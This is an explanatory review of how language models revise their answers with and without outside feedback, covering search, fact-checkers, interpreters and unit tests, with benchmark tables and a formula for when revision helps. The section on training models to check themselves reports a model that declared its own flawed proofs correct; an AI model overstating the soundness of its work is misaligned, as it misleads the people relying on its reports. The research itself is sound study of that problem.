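# Search, fact-checkers, proof assistants and unit tests as feedback for self-correcting language models

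## Self-correction with and without outside feedback

A language model is a program that continues a text one short piece at a time, choosing each piece using probabilities it computes from everything before it. Training on very large amounts of text sets the model's parameters, which normally stay fixed while people use it, so producing a bad answer does not change the model. However, a program around the model can change its input by giving it the original question, its draft answer and some comments, and asking for a new version.

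In a revision loop, a model writes a draft, a checker gives feedback on it, and the model rewrites the draft using that feedback. The loop may run once or many times, and one model can do all three steps under different prompts. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) surveys the early systems and sorts them by when the correction happens. Some systems use feedback during training to change the model's parameters, and others use it during generation to steer or rank half-finished answers. Revision loops use it after the draft is complete, so they also work with models whose parameters the user cannot change.

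The survey's other main division is by the source of feedback. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has only its own judgement of its draft. External feedback comes from another source, such as a different model, a tool or a body of documents. Both kinds existed by 2023. Self-Refine had a model criticise and rewrite its own text, while CRITIC used external tools and Self-Debug used the results of running code.

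Any checker can make two kinds of mistake. It can pass a wrong draft or claim (a false accept), which usually ends the loop with the error still in place. It can also flag a correct one (a false reject) and send it back for rewriting, and the model may then introduce an error.

Four external checkers matter most here.

- **Search.** The loop sends queries about the draft to a search engine and collects passages from the results. A model compares the draft with those passages and rewrites whatever conflicts with them.
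- **Fact-checkers.** A fact-checker splits a long answer into atomic claims, short statements that it can check one at a time. It looks for evidence on each and returns a verdict, such as supported or unsupported.
- **Proof assistants.** A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. When a step fails, the error message goes back to the model.
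- **Unit tests.** A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A failure gives the model a concrete case in which its code misbehaved.

Some systems also use reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores each of a model's many attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

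### Why researchers looked outside the model

If a model can tell that its answer is wrong and produce the right one, why didn't it do so to begin with? Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked roughly this question about intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, and then tested it.

The experiments used three benchmarks on which earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction: GSM8K (1,319 grade-school math word problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions) and HotpotQA (100 questions that require combining several facts, answered here from memory). In response to three successive prompts, the model answered the question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered again with the feedback in view, for at most two rounds. The main models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of correct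 answers. Its last column shows the oracle setting, in which each answer is checked against the true one and the loop stops as soon as they match.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Oracle setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
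| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

The earlier gains reappear only in the last column, where the true answers were used to keep the model from changing right answers. Without the true answers, GPT-3.5 changed right arithmetic answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the sharp drop on CommonSenseQA more specifically to wrong options that often look relevant and to the request to review, which seems to push the model toward another option.

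Some of these numbers are less certain than they look. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 GSM8K problems, so its fall from 95.5% to 89.0% is a net loss of thirteen answers. One round of review lowered the GSM8K score of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on how the prompt asked for the review. But every wording lowered the score, and Kamoi and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in a 2024 survey, with an exception for tasks unusually suited to self-correction.

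Huang and colleagues also found that self-correction can appear to help only because the first prompt was poor. An earlier paper had reported that self-correction raised the score on a constrained writing task from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues moved the requirements from the feedback prompt into the first instruction, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

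### Has the result aged?

Results from newer models partly reverse earlier findings on self-correction without outside feedback. The clearest example is *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five newer models by giving them a second look at their own answers. One task was SAT, a puzzle that involves setting variables to true or false to make a logical formula true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. Across the five models, the second pass turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

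On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 by contrast changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, its score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but only 2.5 of the original 11 percentage points came from answers that stayed correct after revision. That looks more like guessing again than correcting. In Codenames, a word-association game, the same model replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, which lowered its score.

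Within BBEH, the gains were larger on sub-tasks whose answers are easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65, with language models rating the verifiability), which fits the SAT result. Stav and colleagues use a single first answer as their baseline, so they do not measure how much a second attempt from scratch would have gained.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared five models when they revised an earlier answer and when they answered afresh without seeing it, ten times each way. When matching answers to mathematics questions with the reasoning behind them, four of the models did about equally well either way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse when revising (80.9% against 82.9%). All five did worse when revising their predictions of star ratings from film reviews. The paper's text reports no significant gain from revision on any task, but its test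 results include one for Claude 3.5 on questions about the order of events (54.8% against 53.0%). Those models are now old, but GPT-5.2 also did worse on the matching task, falling from 84.2% on the first pass to 83.1% on the second.

Tao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of information, since a model that rereads its own answer gets no new information about what is true. That seems right, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation, because human annotators under the same protocol improved on the matching task, from 83.0% to 88.0% on average. Although a second pass adds no evidence, it adds computation, and sometimes the first pass didn't use enough.

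*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar result for small models. Lee answered every reply, right or wrong, with the same challenge: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had 96 tokens (word pieces) for its response, accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test fell by 1.3 points, a change within the noise. With 1,024 tokens, accuracy rose by 5.7 points, as the model corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and dropped 13.6% of its right ones. However, Lee read the first answer directly from the model's probabilities, before the model could write out any reasoning. The long reply was therefore its first chance to reason, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from reviewing.

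Strong models gain less from a second prompt, possibly because they already correct some errors while writing the first answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes this mid-generation self-correction from review in a follow-up turn. Stav and colleagues suggest mid-generation self-correction as one possible reason for Gemini Pro's small gains.

### What revision puts at risk

A little arithmetic explains why the same habit can help one model and hurt another. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *k* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

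(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

which is positive only while *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B in Lee's long-reply setting the threshold is about 76%, and the model started at 66%, so it gained. A model that starts at 95% has few errors to repair and a great many right answers to lose.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) has the widest count of how often models fix wrong answers and spoil correct ones when they revise, covering 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (a test of causal inference). These proportions are rough because prompts and length limits differed between settings. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers and changed 159 correct answers to wrong ones.

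The most striking gain in the set is Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5-point improvement on GSM8K, but it deserves some suspicion. Revision made 19.1% of the initially correct answers wrong, and the starting score was only 17.4%. Three years earlier, the older (though much larger) Llama-2 had scored 62% on a sample of the same problems. The weak first attempt probably explains much of the improvement, as it did in the writing task that Huang and colleagues re-ran.

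More rounds of revision could in principle make up for an unreliable self-check. If *c* and *k* stayed constant, repeated revision would move accuracy toward *c*/(*c* + *k*), whatever its starting value. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) builds on this idea, treating the loop as a random process that needs only a slight bias toward improvement to converge on a correct solution. It also cites a verify-and-refine system by Huang and Yang that helped leading proprietary models reach gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025.

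These rates can change between rounds, though. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight models write their reasoning in separate steps, judge the result, find the first bad step and resume from just before it. Overall, this repaired 10.8% of the wrong answers and broke 3.9% of the right ones, which is a decent result. But the models flagged about a quarter of correct answers as wrong, and they became much worse at recognizing correct answers over successive rounds. Some of this decline may be a selection effect, because answers that pass the check leave the loop while misjudged ones remain. Either way, later rounds contain more false rejects.

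Models also accept wrong solutions, and it matters whose work they are checking. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, drew four solutions per problem from small models. Whenever the solutions disagreed, a checker chose among them without rewriting any. When the model checked its own solutions, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.3 points below a plain majority vote on three test sets. When a stronger independent model checked the same candidates with the same prompt, accuracy was 3.5 to 5.9 points above the vote. The self-checking models judged their own reasoning sound roughly ten times as often as the independent checker did.

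That comparison changes both independence and strength. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports a finding by Tsui that holds strength fixed. Fourteen open models without a separate reasoning stage often failed to correct errors in their own output that they corrected when the same errors were presented as someone else's text. The average rate of this blind spot was 64.5%. So at least part of the problem comes from how a model treats its own draft, and a more capable model may still have it.

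### Training models to check themselves

The models discussed so far were not specially trained to correct themselves, and such training makes a considerable difference. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) started from a model that tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for both good proofs and honest assessments of them, so that admitting an error earned a higher reward than falsely claiming success. After this training, the average quality of proofs rose as the model revised them over up to eight attempts. With a much larger search, in which each problem began with 64 candidate proofs and 64 checks of each, the model scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

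*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) shows the sharpest contrast between trained and untrained checking. It uses science questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly less than a fifth of the time. The model scored 11.5% without checking and 11.4% with an untrained copy of itself as the checker, so the extra rounds did not help. With a trained copy, it scored 42.4%. The training method relies on flaws being easier to find with a correct solution at hand. One copy of the model sees the reference solution and comments on the draft, and a second copy learns to produce the same comments without seeing the solution. In use, the checker needs no reference solutions.

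Training a model to solve problems does not reliably teach it to judge solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. For the smallest model, training on solving barely changed its accuracy at judging another model's solutions (45.6% to 46.0%), while training on judging raised it to 62.3%. The largest model's accuracy at judging improved nearly as much with either kind of training. Surprisingly, the models trained only to judge also solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them.

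All of this correction arguably depends on outside feedback, which was provided during training: mathematicians' scores for Shao and colleagues, reference solutions for Wu and Raghunathan, and answer keys for Chen and colleagues. A person who builds a revision loop around an existing model benefits only if its developer has already done that training, in a field where somebody could judge which answers were right.

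## How to tell whether a revision loop helps

The rates *c* (wrong answers repaired) and *k* (right answers spoiled) from the previous section each combine two events. The checker flags a draft, and the model then repairs or spoils it. With an external checker, it makes sense to count these events separately, because a builder can replace the checker without changing the model.

Suppose a share *a* of first drafts is right. The checker flags wrong drafts at rate *r* and right ones at rate *f*, so its false accept rate is 1 − *r* and its false reject rate is *f*. When the model rewrites a flagged draft, it fixes a wrong one with probability *q* and breaks a right one with probability *b*. Drafts that pass stay as they are. The loop therefore fixes a fraction *rq* of the wrong drafts and breaks a fraction *fb* of the right ones, and accuracy afterwards is

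*a* + (1 − *a*)*rq* − *afb*.

Suppose a checker flags 70% of wrong drafts (*r* = 0.7) and 10% of right ones (*f* = 0.1), and the model fixes half of the flagged wrong drafts (*q* = 0.5) and breaks half of the flagged right ones (*b* = 0.5). If the model starts at 80% accuracy, 200 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong. The checker flags 140 of these, and the model fixes 70. The checker also flags 80 of the 800 right drafts, and the model breaks 40, so accuracy rises to 83%. If the model starts at 95%, only 50 drafts are wrong. The loop fixes about 18 of them but breaks about 48 of the 950 right ones, so accuracy falls to 92%. At these rates, the loop raises accuracy only if the model starts below 87.5%.

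Equivalently, revision produces a gain when the checker's *r*/*f* exceeds *ab*/((1 − *a*)*q*). If *q* = *b*, the ratio must be above 4 for the weaker model and above 19 for the stronger one. This checker's ratio is 7, so revision helps only the weaker model. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) gives the same formula and threshold for models that revise only when their own confidence is low.

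For a strong model, false rejects matter most. If the checker caught every error and the model fixed them all, a model with 95% accuracy would gain only a quarter of a percentage point with *f* and *b* unchanged. Cutting the false-reject rate *f* from 10% to 3%, with no other change, would gain slightly more.

In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, five models reviewed their own answers without outside help. They improved 233 answers and worsened 342. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones, where there were fewer right answers to lose. Most of the worsened answers (69.6%) were spoiled because the model found a nonexistent problem in a correct answer.

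In the oracle setting, the true answers replace the checker, so *r* = 1 and *f* = 0. Accuracy becomes *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*, which cannot be lower than *a*. A gain in this setting shows that the model can sometimes fix a draft known to be wrong, but it does not show whether a loop with a real checker would help.

The formula's four rates are not independent. A new checker may flag different drafts and give more or less useful feedback, so *q* and *b* can change along with *r* and *f*.

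### Estimating the rates from a labelled sample

To estimate the rates, a builder needs a sample of tasks with known answers, similar to those the loop will handle in use. The builder runs the loop on each task, saves the first draft, the checker's verdict and the final version, and uses the known answers only afterwards, to mark the drafts. The estimate of *r* is the share of wrong drafts that the checker flagged, and the estimate of *q* is the share of those flagged drafts that end up right. The builder estimates *f* and *b* in the same way from the right drafts.

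Strong models produce few wrong drafts, which makes *r* and *q* hard to estimate. On 200 tasks, a model with 95% accuracy produces about ten wrong drafts. If the checker catches seven, the estimate of *r* is 70%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. The estimate of *q* is then based on only seven drafts.

To test whether an overall gain is more than luck, Stav and colleagues use McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers fixed with the number broken and ignores those that stayed right or stayed wrong. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's three-point gain on SAT was statistically significant because the model fixed 3.0% of all answers and broke none. Mistral Large gained as much on Humanity's Last Exam, but it fixed 9.0% and broke 6.0%, and its gain was not significant.

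Some apparent fixes are only changes in format. A grading program usually marks an answer wrong if it can't find it in the model's text. If the first draft ran out of space before stating the answer and the second didn't, the grader can record a correction even though the model's reasoning led to the same answer both times. Chen, Qu and Wang measured this effect in models that reviewed their own work. In the 12 combinations of model and task where a meaningful share of answers was unreadable, accuracy changed more because answers became readable or unreadable than because one readable answer replaced another. Two much larger models showed apparent gains of up to 27.5 points, none of which came from answers that the grader could read both times. This could happen in any loop with an automatic grader, so counting unreadable answers separately is useful.

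A simpler account uses only *c* and *k*. In a loop that rewrites only flagged drafts, *c* = *rq* and *k* = *fb*. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) measures both for individual steps in a larger system. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same pair, but counts the right answers kept instead of those lost.

The share of wrong answers a step corrects and the share of right answers it spoils are enough to decide whether it helps, even if the step has no checker. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing Mistral's worked solutions. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of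 its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

However, a builder can't tell from two rates alone what to repair. A correction rate of 10% could come from a checker that misses most errors or from a model that cannot act on good feedback. The four-rate version separates these cases, but each estimate uses fewer examples.

Published totals often aren't enough to calculate even the share of wrong answers a model fixes and the share of right answers it breaks. Reitich works through the first round of GPT-4's self-review in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, where the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. GPT-4 could have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or fixed all nine and broken seventeen. In the oracle run, GPT-4 never revised a right answer, so the rise from 191 to 195 means it fixed exactly four wrong ones.

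Rates measured on one set of tasks may not hold on another. Reitich estimated them on two batches of arithmetic problems and predicted Mistral's accuracy on a third. The predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the third batch had the same mix of difficulty, but by 7.1 points when it contained only one level of difficulty. Using separate rates for each level cut that error to about 3.8 points.

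The rates also depend on what the model sees while it revises. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included helper material written by Mistral, Llama broke 100. Every program started out correct, so this experiment measures only the damage. The same material might have helped with programs that failed.

### Scoring the checker on its own

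Comparing checkers by their accuracy can mislead. If 95% of drafts are right, a checker that passes everything is 95% accurate but catches no errors.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose a better score, which they call verifier gain. It is the share of accepted drafts that are right, minus the share of all drafts that are right. It estimates the benefit of fresh sampling, in which the system discards each flagged draft and generates new ones until one passes. In the symbols used above, the share of accepted drafts that are right is

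*a*(1 − *f*) / [*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)].

For the example checker, this comes to 92.3% when the model starts at 80% and 98.3% when it starts at 95%. The same checker lowered the stronger model's accuracy by three points in a revision loop, but raises it by about three points when the system discards flagged drafts and the model starts again. False rejects do much less harm here because a strong model that starts again on a question it had right will probably get it right again, whereas in the example, revising a correct answer made it wrong half the time.

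This calculation overestimates how much fresh sampling helps because it treats all questions as equally hard. Real errors cluster on questions where the next draft is likely to be wrong too. Still, when Lu and colleagues tested the score on 144 pairings of a solving model and a checking model, it tracked the actual improvement reasonably well, and more closely with ten attempts than with three.

Their full study covers 37 models and nine sets of tasks, and the models checked solutions without any tools. Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from a checker in a different model family. Checkers accepted wrong solutions more often when their own solutions were similar to the solver's. Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, and they appeared to check their work already while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's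 solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families.

Checking also helped more with Sudoku, logic problems and school mathematics than with factual recall, where judging an answer takes about as much knowledge as producing it. A search engine can supply some of the missing knowledge, and a 2023 experiment measured how much difference this made to models of the time.

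### CRITIC, with and without its tools

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) ran one revision loop with three different tools, then ran it again without them. The models are long out of date, but the design separates the tools' contribution from the effect of simply asking the model again.

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. It uses a tool to check the answer and writes a critique that includes the tool's output.
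3. If the critique finds the answer correct, the loop returns it.
4. Otherwise, the model writes a new answer with the question, the old answer and the critique in view, and goes back to step 2 until it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

The models needed no extra training, only a few worked examples in the prompt. In the question-answering and mathematics experiments, the loop also stopped when two corrections in a row left the result unchanged. Because the model interprets the evidence the tool supplies, an error by either can lead the loop to accept a wrong answer.

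For factual questions, the model wrote Google search queries, and the program fetched the top page and returned a passage of at most 400 characters. For mathematics, the model answered with a short Python program, and an interpreter returned either an error message or the computed value. The loop also used Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, to make continuations of a text less offensive.

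The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. HotpotQA, AmbigNQ and TriviaQA are sets of factual questions, with a sample of 500 from each. GSM8K, SVAMP and TabMWP are sets of math problems.

| Model and test | First draft | Revised without tool | Revised with tool | Oracle setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
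| gpt-3.5-turbo, HotpotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, SVAMP | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, TabMWP | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |
| text-davinci-003, AmbigNQ | 44.2 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 59.8 |
| text-davinci-003, TriviaQA | 67.4 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| text-davinci-003, HotpotQA | 33.7 | 34.9 | 38.7 | 43.1 |
| text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 70.1 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 77.4 |
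| text-davinci-003, SVAMP | 84.0 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 91.0 |
| text-davinci-003, TabMWP | 64.6 | 84.9 | 87.6 | 95.0 |

Search improved both the model's answers and its ability to assess them. On AmbigNQ, gpt-3.5-turbo gained 3.4 points from revising its answers without search, and the search results added another 6.8. On HotpotQA, it assessed its answers correctly 54.0% of the time without search, barely better than chance, and 76.5% of the time with it.

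The interpreter contributed less, adding between 1.2 and 2.0 points for gpt-3.5-turbo over revision without it. The types of error on GSM8K may explain why. Of the 363 wrong programs, only 21 produced an error message. Another 61 returned an implausible value, such as a negative number where none made sense, and the model fixed 57.4% of those. The remaining 281 ran normally and returned a plausible wrong number, so the interpreter's output did not reveal the mistake, and the model fixed 26.7% of them.

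These counts also reproduce the reported GSM8K score of 0.782. The loop fixed 32.2% of the wrong answers and broke 4.3% of the right ones, and 0.725 + 0.275 × 0.322 − 0.725 × 0.043 = 0.782. At those rates, the loop would lower the score if more than about 88% of the first drafts were right. The oracle score of 83.9 implies that the loop fixed about 41% of the wrong answers, so using the true answers did more than protect right drafts. Presumably it also stopped the loop when it reached a right answer, before a later round could lose it.

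Revision sometimes lowered scores or did worse than majority voting. On SVAMP, text-davinci-003 fell from 84.0 to 80.7 both with and without the interpreter, although the oracle setting showed a gain of seven points. On TriviaQA, majority voting over ten independent answers from gpt-3.5-turbo scored 75.4, against 75.1 for the loop with search. With the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, voting over twenty answers scored 64.7, against 57.5 for the loop.

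The toxicity result is probably the least informative, even though it looks the most impressive. Perspective API both checked the text during revision and graded the final output, so any offensive text it missed would have counted as a success. Gou and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a failure if any continuation scored above 50% for toxicity. The loop, which kept rewriting until the score fell below 10%, cut gpt-3.5-turbo's failures from 19.2% to 4.0%. Revision without Perspective API's scores raised them to 22.3%.

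Reference answers can be wrong too. When Gou and colleagues examined HotpotQA failures by hand, they attributed 49% of the errors left after revision to ambiguous, incorrect or outdated labels. If a checker rightly accepts an answer that a faulty label marks wrong, this is counted as a false accept, which can make the checker look worse than it is.

### What makes a comparison fair

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the early literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that many reported gains came from the design of the experiment. Their checklist depends on whether the experimenter wants to show that revision improves on the best first draft the system could have written, or that the final output beats other methods, whatever the first draft was like.

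Either claim requires that no true answers enter the loop. RCI, an early method in which a model criticizes its own output, does not meet this requirement because it used the true answers to decide when to stop. Neither does Reflexion on HotpotQA, where its feedback told the model whether its answer matched the reference, though its coding experiments used program execution instead. Access to the true answers can change the results greatly. In figures that Gou and colleagues reproduce, Self-Refine raised the GSM8K score of Codex, an early code-writing model, from 71.3 to 76.2 with the true answers (the oracle setting) and lowered it to 26.7 without them.

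To show that revision beats the best first draft, a study also needs to give that draft good instructions and access to the same tools. Self-Refine does not meet this standard because some of its first-draft prompts contained unsuitable instructions or wrong examples. The early revision experiments in Constitutional AI, a method for making replies less harmful, also fall short because they did not ask for a harmless reply at the start. RARR and ReFeed brought in outside documents only after the first draft, which is a reasonable way to build a product but cannot show that revising is better than searching first.

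Kamoi and colleagues count CRITIC as fair on this point because it includes runs in which the model could search while writing its first draft. Those runs weaken the main result considerably. On HotpotQA, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 39.1 when it searched for its first answer, so the loop's 40.3 is a gain of about one point, not the 7.6 points in the table. Applying the loop to that stronger draft lowered the score to 37.9. On AmbigNQ there was still a gain, from 52.0 to 60.4. For mathematics, Kamoi and colleagues accept a first draft written without the interpreter, because there was no easy way to use one before a program existed. That exception no longer applies to a system that can run code while writing its first answer.

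Experimenters who claim that revision beats other methods have to compare it with baselines that use similar amounts of compute. The original evaluation of multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticize each other's answers, compared it with a majority vote over three answers, although debate used more. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on GSM8K with equal numbers of responses, and voting did better. With six responses, debate scored 83.2 and voting 85.3. With nine, debate scored 83.0 and voting 88.2. Voting only works when answers can match exactly, so for programs or long texts a more suitable baseline is to generate several drafts and use the same checker to choose one. Later studies of code repair similarly compare it with sampling new programs.

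The number of responses is only a rough measure of the resources a method uses. In CRITIC, the ten-answer vote used a larger number of complete answers than the revision loop, but the loop also generated critiques and ran searches. Methods can rank differently by tokens, money and waiting time, so a builder has to decide which of these is scarce.

The checklist also covers negative results. When a study finds that revision doesn't help, Kamoi and colleagues ask the researchers to use strong feedback prompts and to say so if the experiment left out tools that a real user would have. They also recommend measuring feedback quality directly, for example by how well it detects errors. Without that measurement, readers can't tell whether the loop failed because the checker missed the errors or because the model couldn't fix them.

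## Checking an answer against web search and rewriting it

Search helped CRITIC on factual questions, but those questions had short answers that could be graded against a reference. A paragraph may contain half a dozen claims, some right and some wrong, and in real use there is no reference for it. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built *RARR*, a revision loop for such texts, and later systems have borrowed many of its steps.

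The goal of the loop is attribution, which means that an identified source supports each statement. Gao and colleagues mostly avoid calling this "fact-checking", because a source can support a statement and still be wrong.

### How RARR revises a draft

RARR mostly works by prompting PaLM, a large Google model of the time, with a few worked examples. One example starts from a draft stating that breathing switches back and forth between the nostrils, about every 45 minutes during sleep, to prevent a buildup of mucus.

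1. **Write questions.** The model writes questions that cover everything in the draft that needs checking, such as how often the nostrils switch and why. The program runs this step three times and keeps all the questions, because a single run may miss a claim.
2. **Search.** The program sends each question to Google and fetches five pages.
3. **Select a passage.** It cuts the pages into overlapping passages of four sentences. A small relevance model scores them, and the program keeps the best one for each question.
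4. **Compare.** The model states the answer that the draft implies and the answer that the passage implies, then judges whether they agree. Here the draft implies 45 minutes and the passage about two hours.
5. **Edit only on disagreement.** The model picks out the words that conflict with the passage and changes as little as possible. "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours".
6. **Reject oversized edits.** The program discards any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text.

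The program repeats the last three steps for every question, each time on the latest version of the text. It then chooses up to five passages that together best cover the questions, and returns them with the text as an attribution report.

The nostril example has a small flaw, because the passage supports the new number but not the full sentence. It gives two hours as an average from a small 2016 study and does not mention sleep, but the corrected sentence still begins "When you sleep".

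The comparison step keeps the model from editing the answer every time it retrieves a passage. Without this step, the model changed a correct-looking statement that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. It replaced "ocean currents" with "ballast water" because the retrieved passage described ballast water as a common route for invasive marine species in general.

Writing neutral questions helps because a query that already contains the draft's claim tends to find pages that agree with it. Gao and colleagues used a draft sentence claiming that California produces the most peaches as a search query and found an article that repeated the claim. Asking which state produces the most peaches led them to a newer article with a different answer.

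### Attribution and preservation

To measure attribution, human raters look at each sentence *s* of the revised text *y* and at the attribution report *A*. A sentence scores 1 if the raters would accept the statement "According to *A*, *s*", and 0 otherwise. The text's score is the average:

Attr(*y*, *A*) = average over *s* in *y* of AIS(*s*, *A*),

where AIS stands for "attributable to identified sources". For development work, Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a language model that estimates the probability NLI(*e*, *s*) that passage *e* implies sentence *s*. Each sentence gets the score of its best passage:

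Attr_auto(*y*, *A*) = average over *s* in *y* of max over *e* in *A* of NLI(*e*, *s*).

Preservation compares the revised text *y* with the draft *x*. It uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other:

Pres_Lev(*x*, *y*) = max(1 − Lev(*x*, *y*) / length(*x*), 0).

Turning "45 minutes" into "2 hours" takes seven single-character changes in a draft of 170 characters, so preservation is 1 − 7/170, or about 0.96. Because a small edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, raters also judge whether the revision fully keeps the draft's intent, and preservation counts as 0 if it doesn't.

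Gao and colleagues combine attribution and preservation in a harmonic mean, 2 × Attr × Pres / (Attr + Pres), which is low whenever either score is low. Both are needed because either score is easy to maximise alone. Replacing the draft with a retrieved page gives perfect attribution, since the page supports itself, but the result may no longer answer the question. Perfect preservation only requires leaving the draft unchanged, which also keeps its errors.

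The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia passages, when both use the same evidence. The three sets of 150 drafts are answers to factual questions (Natural Questions), chains of reasoning (StrategyQA) and replies in a conversation (QReCC). All figures in the table are percentages.

| Drafts and editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent kept | Preservation | Combined score |
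|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| Natural Questions, RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| StrategyQA, EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| StrategyQA, RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| QReCC, EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| QReCC, RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 | 41.5 |

EFEC improved attribution more, but often by shrinking a whole passage to one sentence. RARR kept the text usable, but more than half of the sentences still lacked full support. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the factual drafts by hand until every sentence had a source, preservation was still 88%, so small edits could have achieved much more. They suspect that much of RARR's shortfall came from the search stage.

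Neither score measures truth, so Gao and colleagues also checked whether a reader of the revised text would get the right answer. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by roughly 5%. On StrategyQA, it fell slightly with every editor they tried, by up to 2.6%. One draft argued that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand, so he needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected five fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged. A loop that edits one claim at a time needs another pass to check whether the rest of the argument still follows.

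### When to search, how much to read and how much to change

A search before drafting gives the model evidence from the start, but the query can only use what the question mentions. A draft supplies more names and relationships to search for, some of which may be wrong. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, describes how a model answering a question with several steps can misidentify the person who links two facts, then use all its later searches to build a coherent answer about somebody else.

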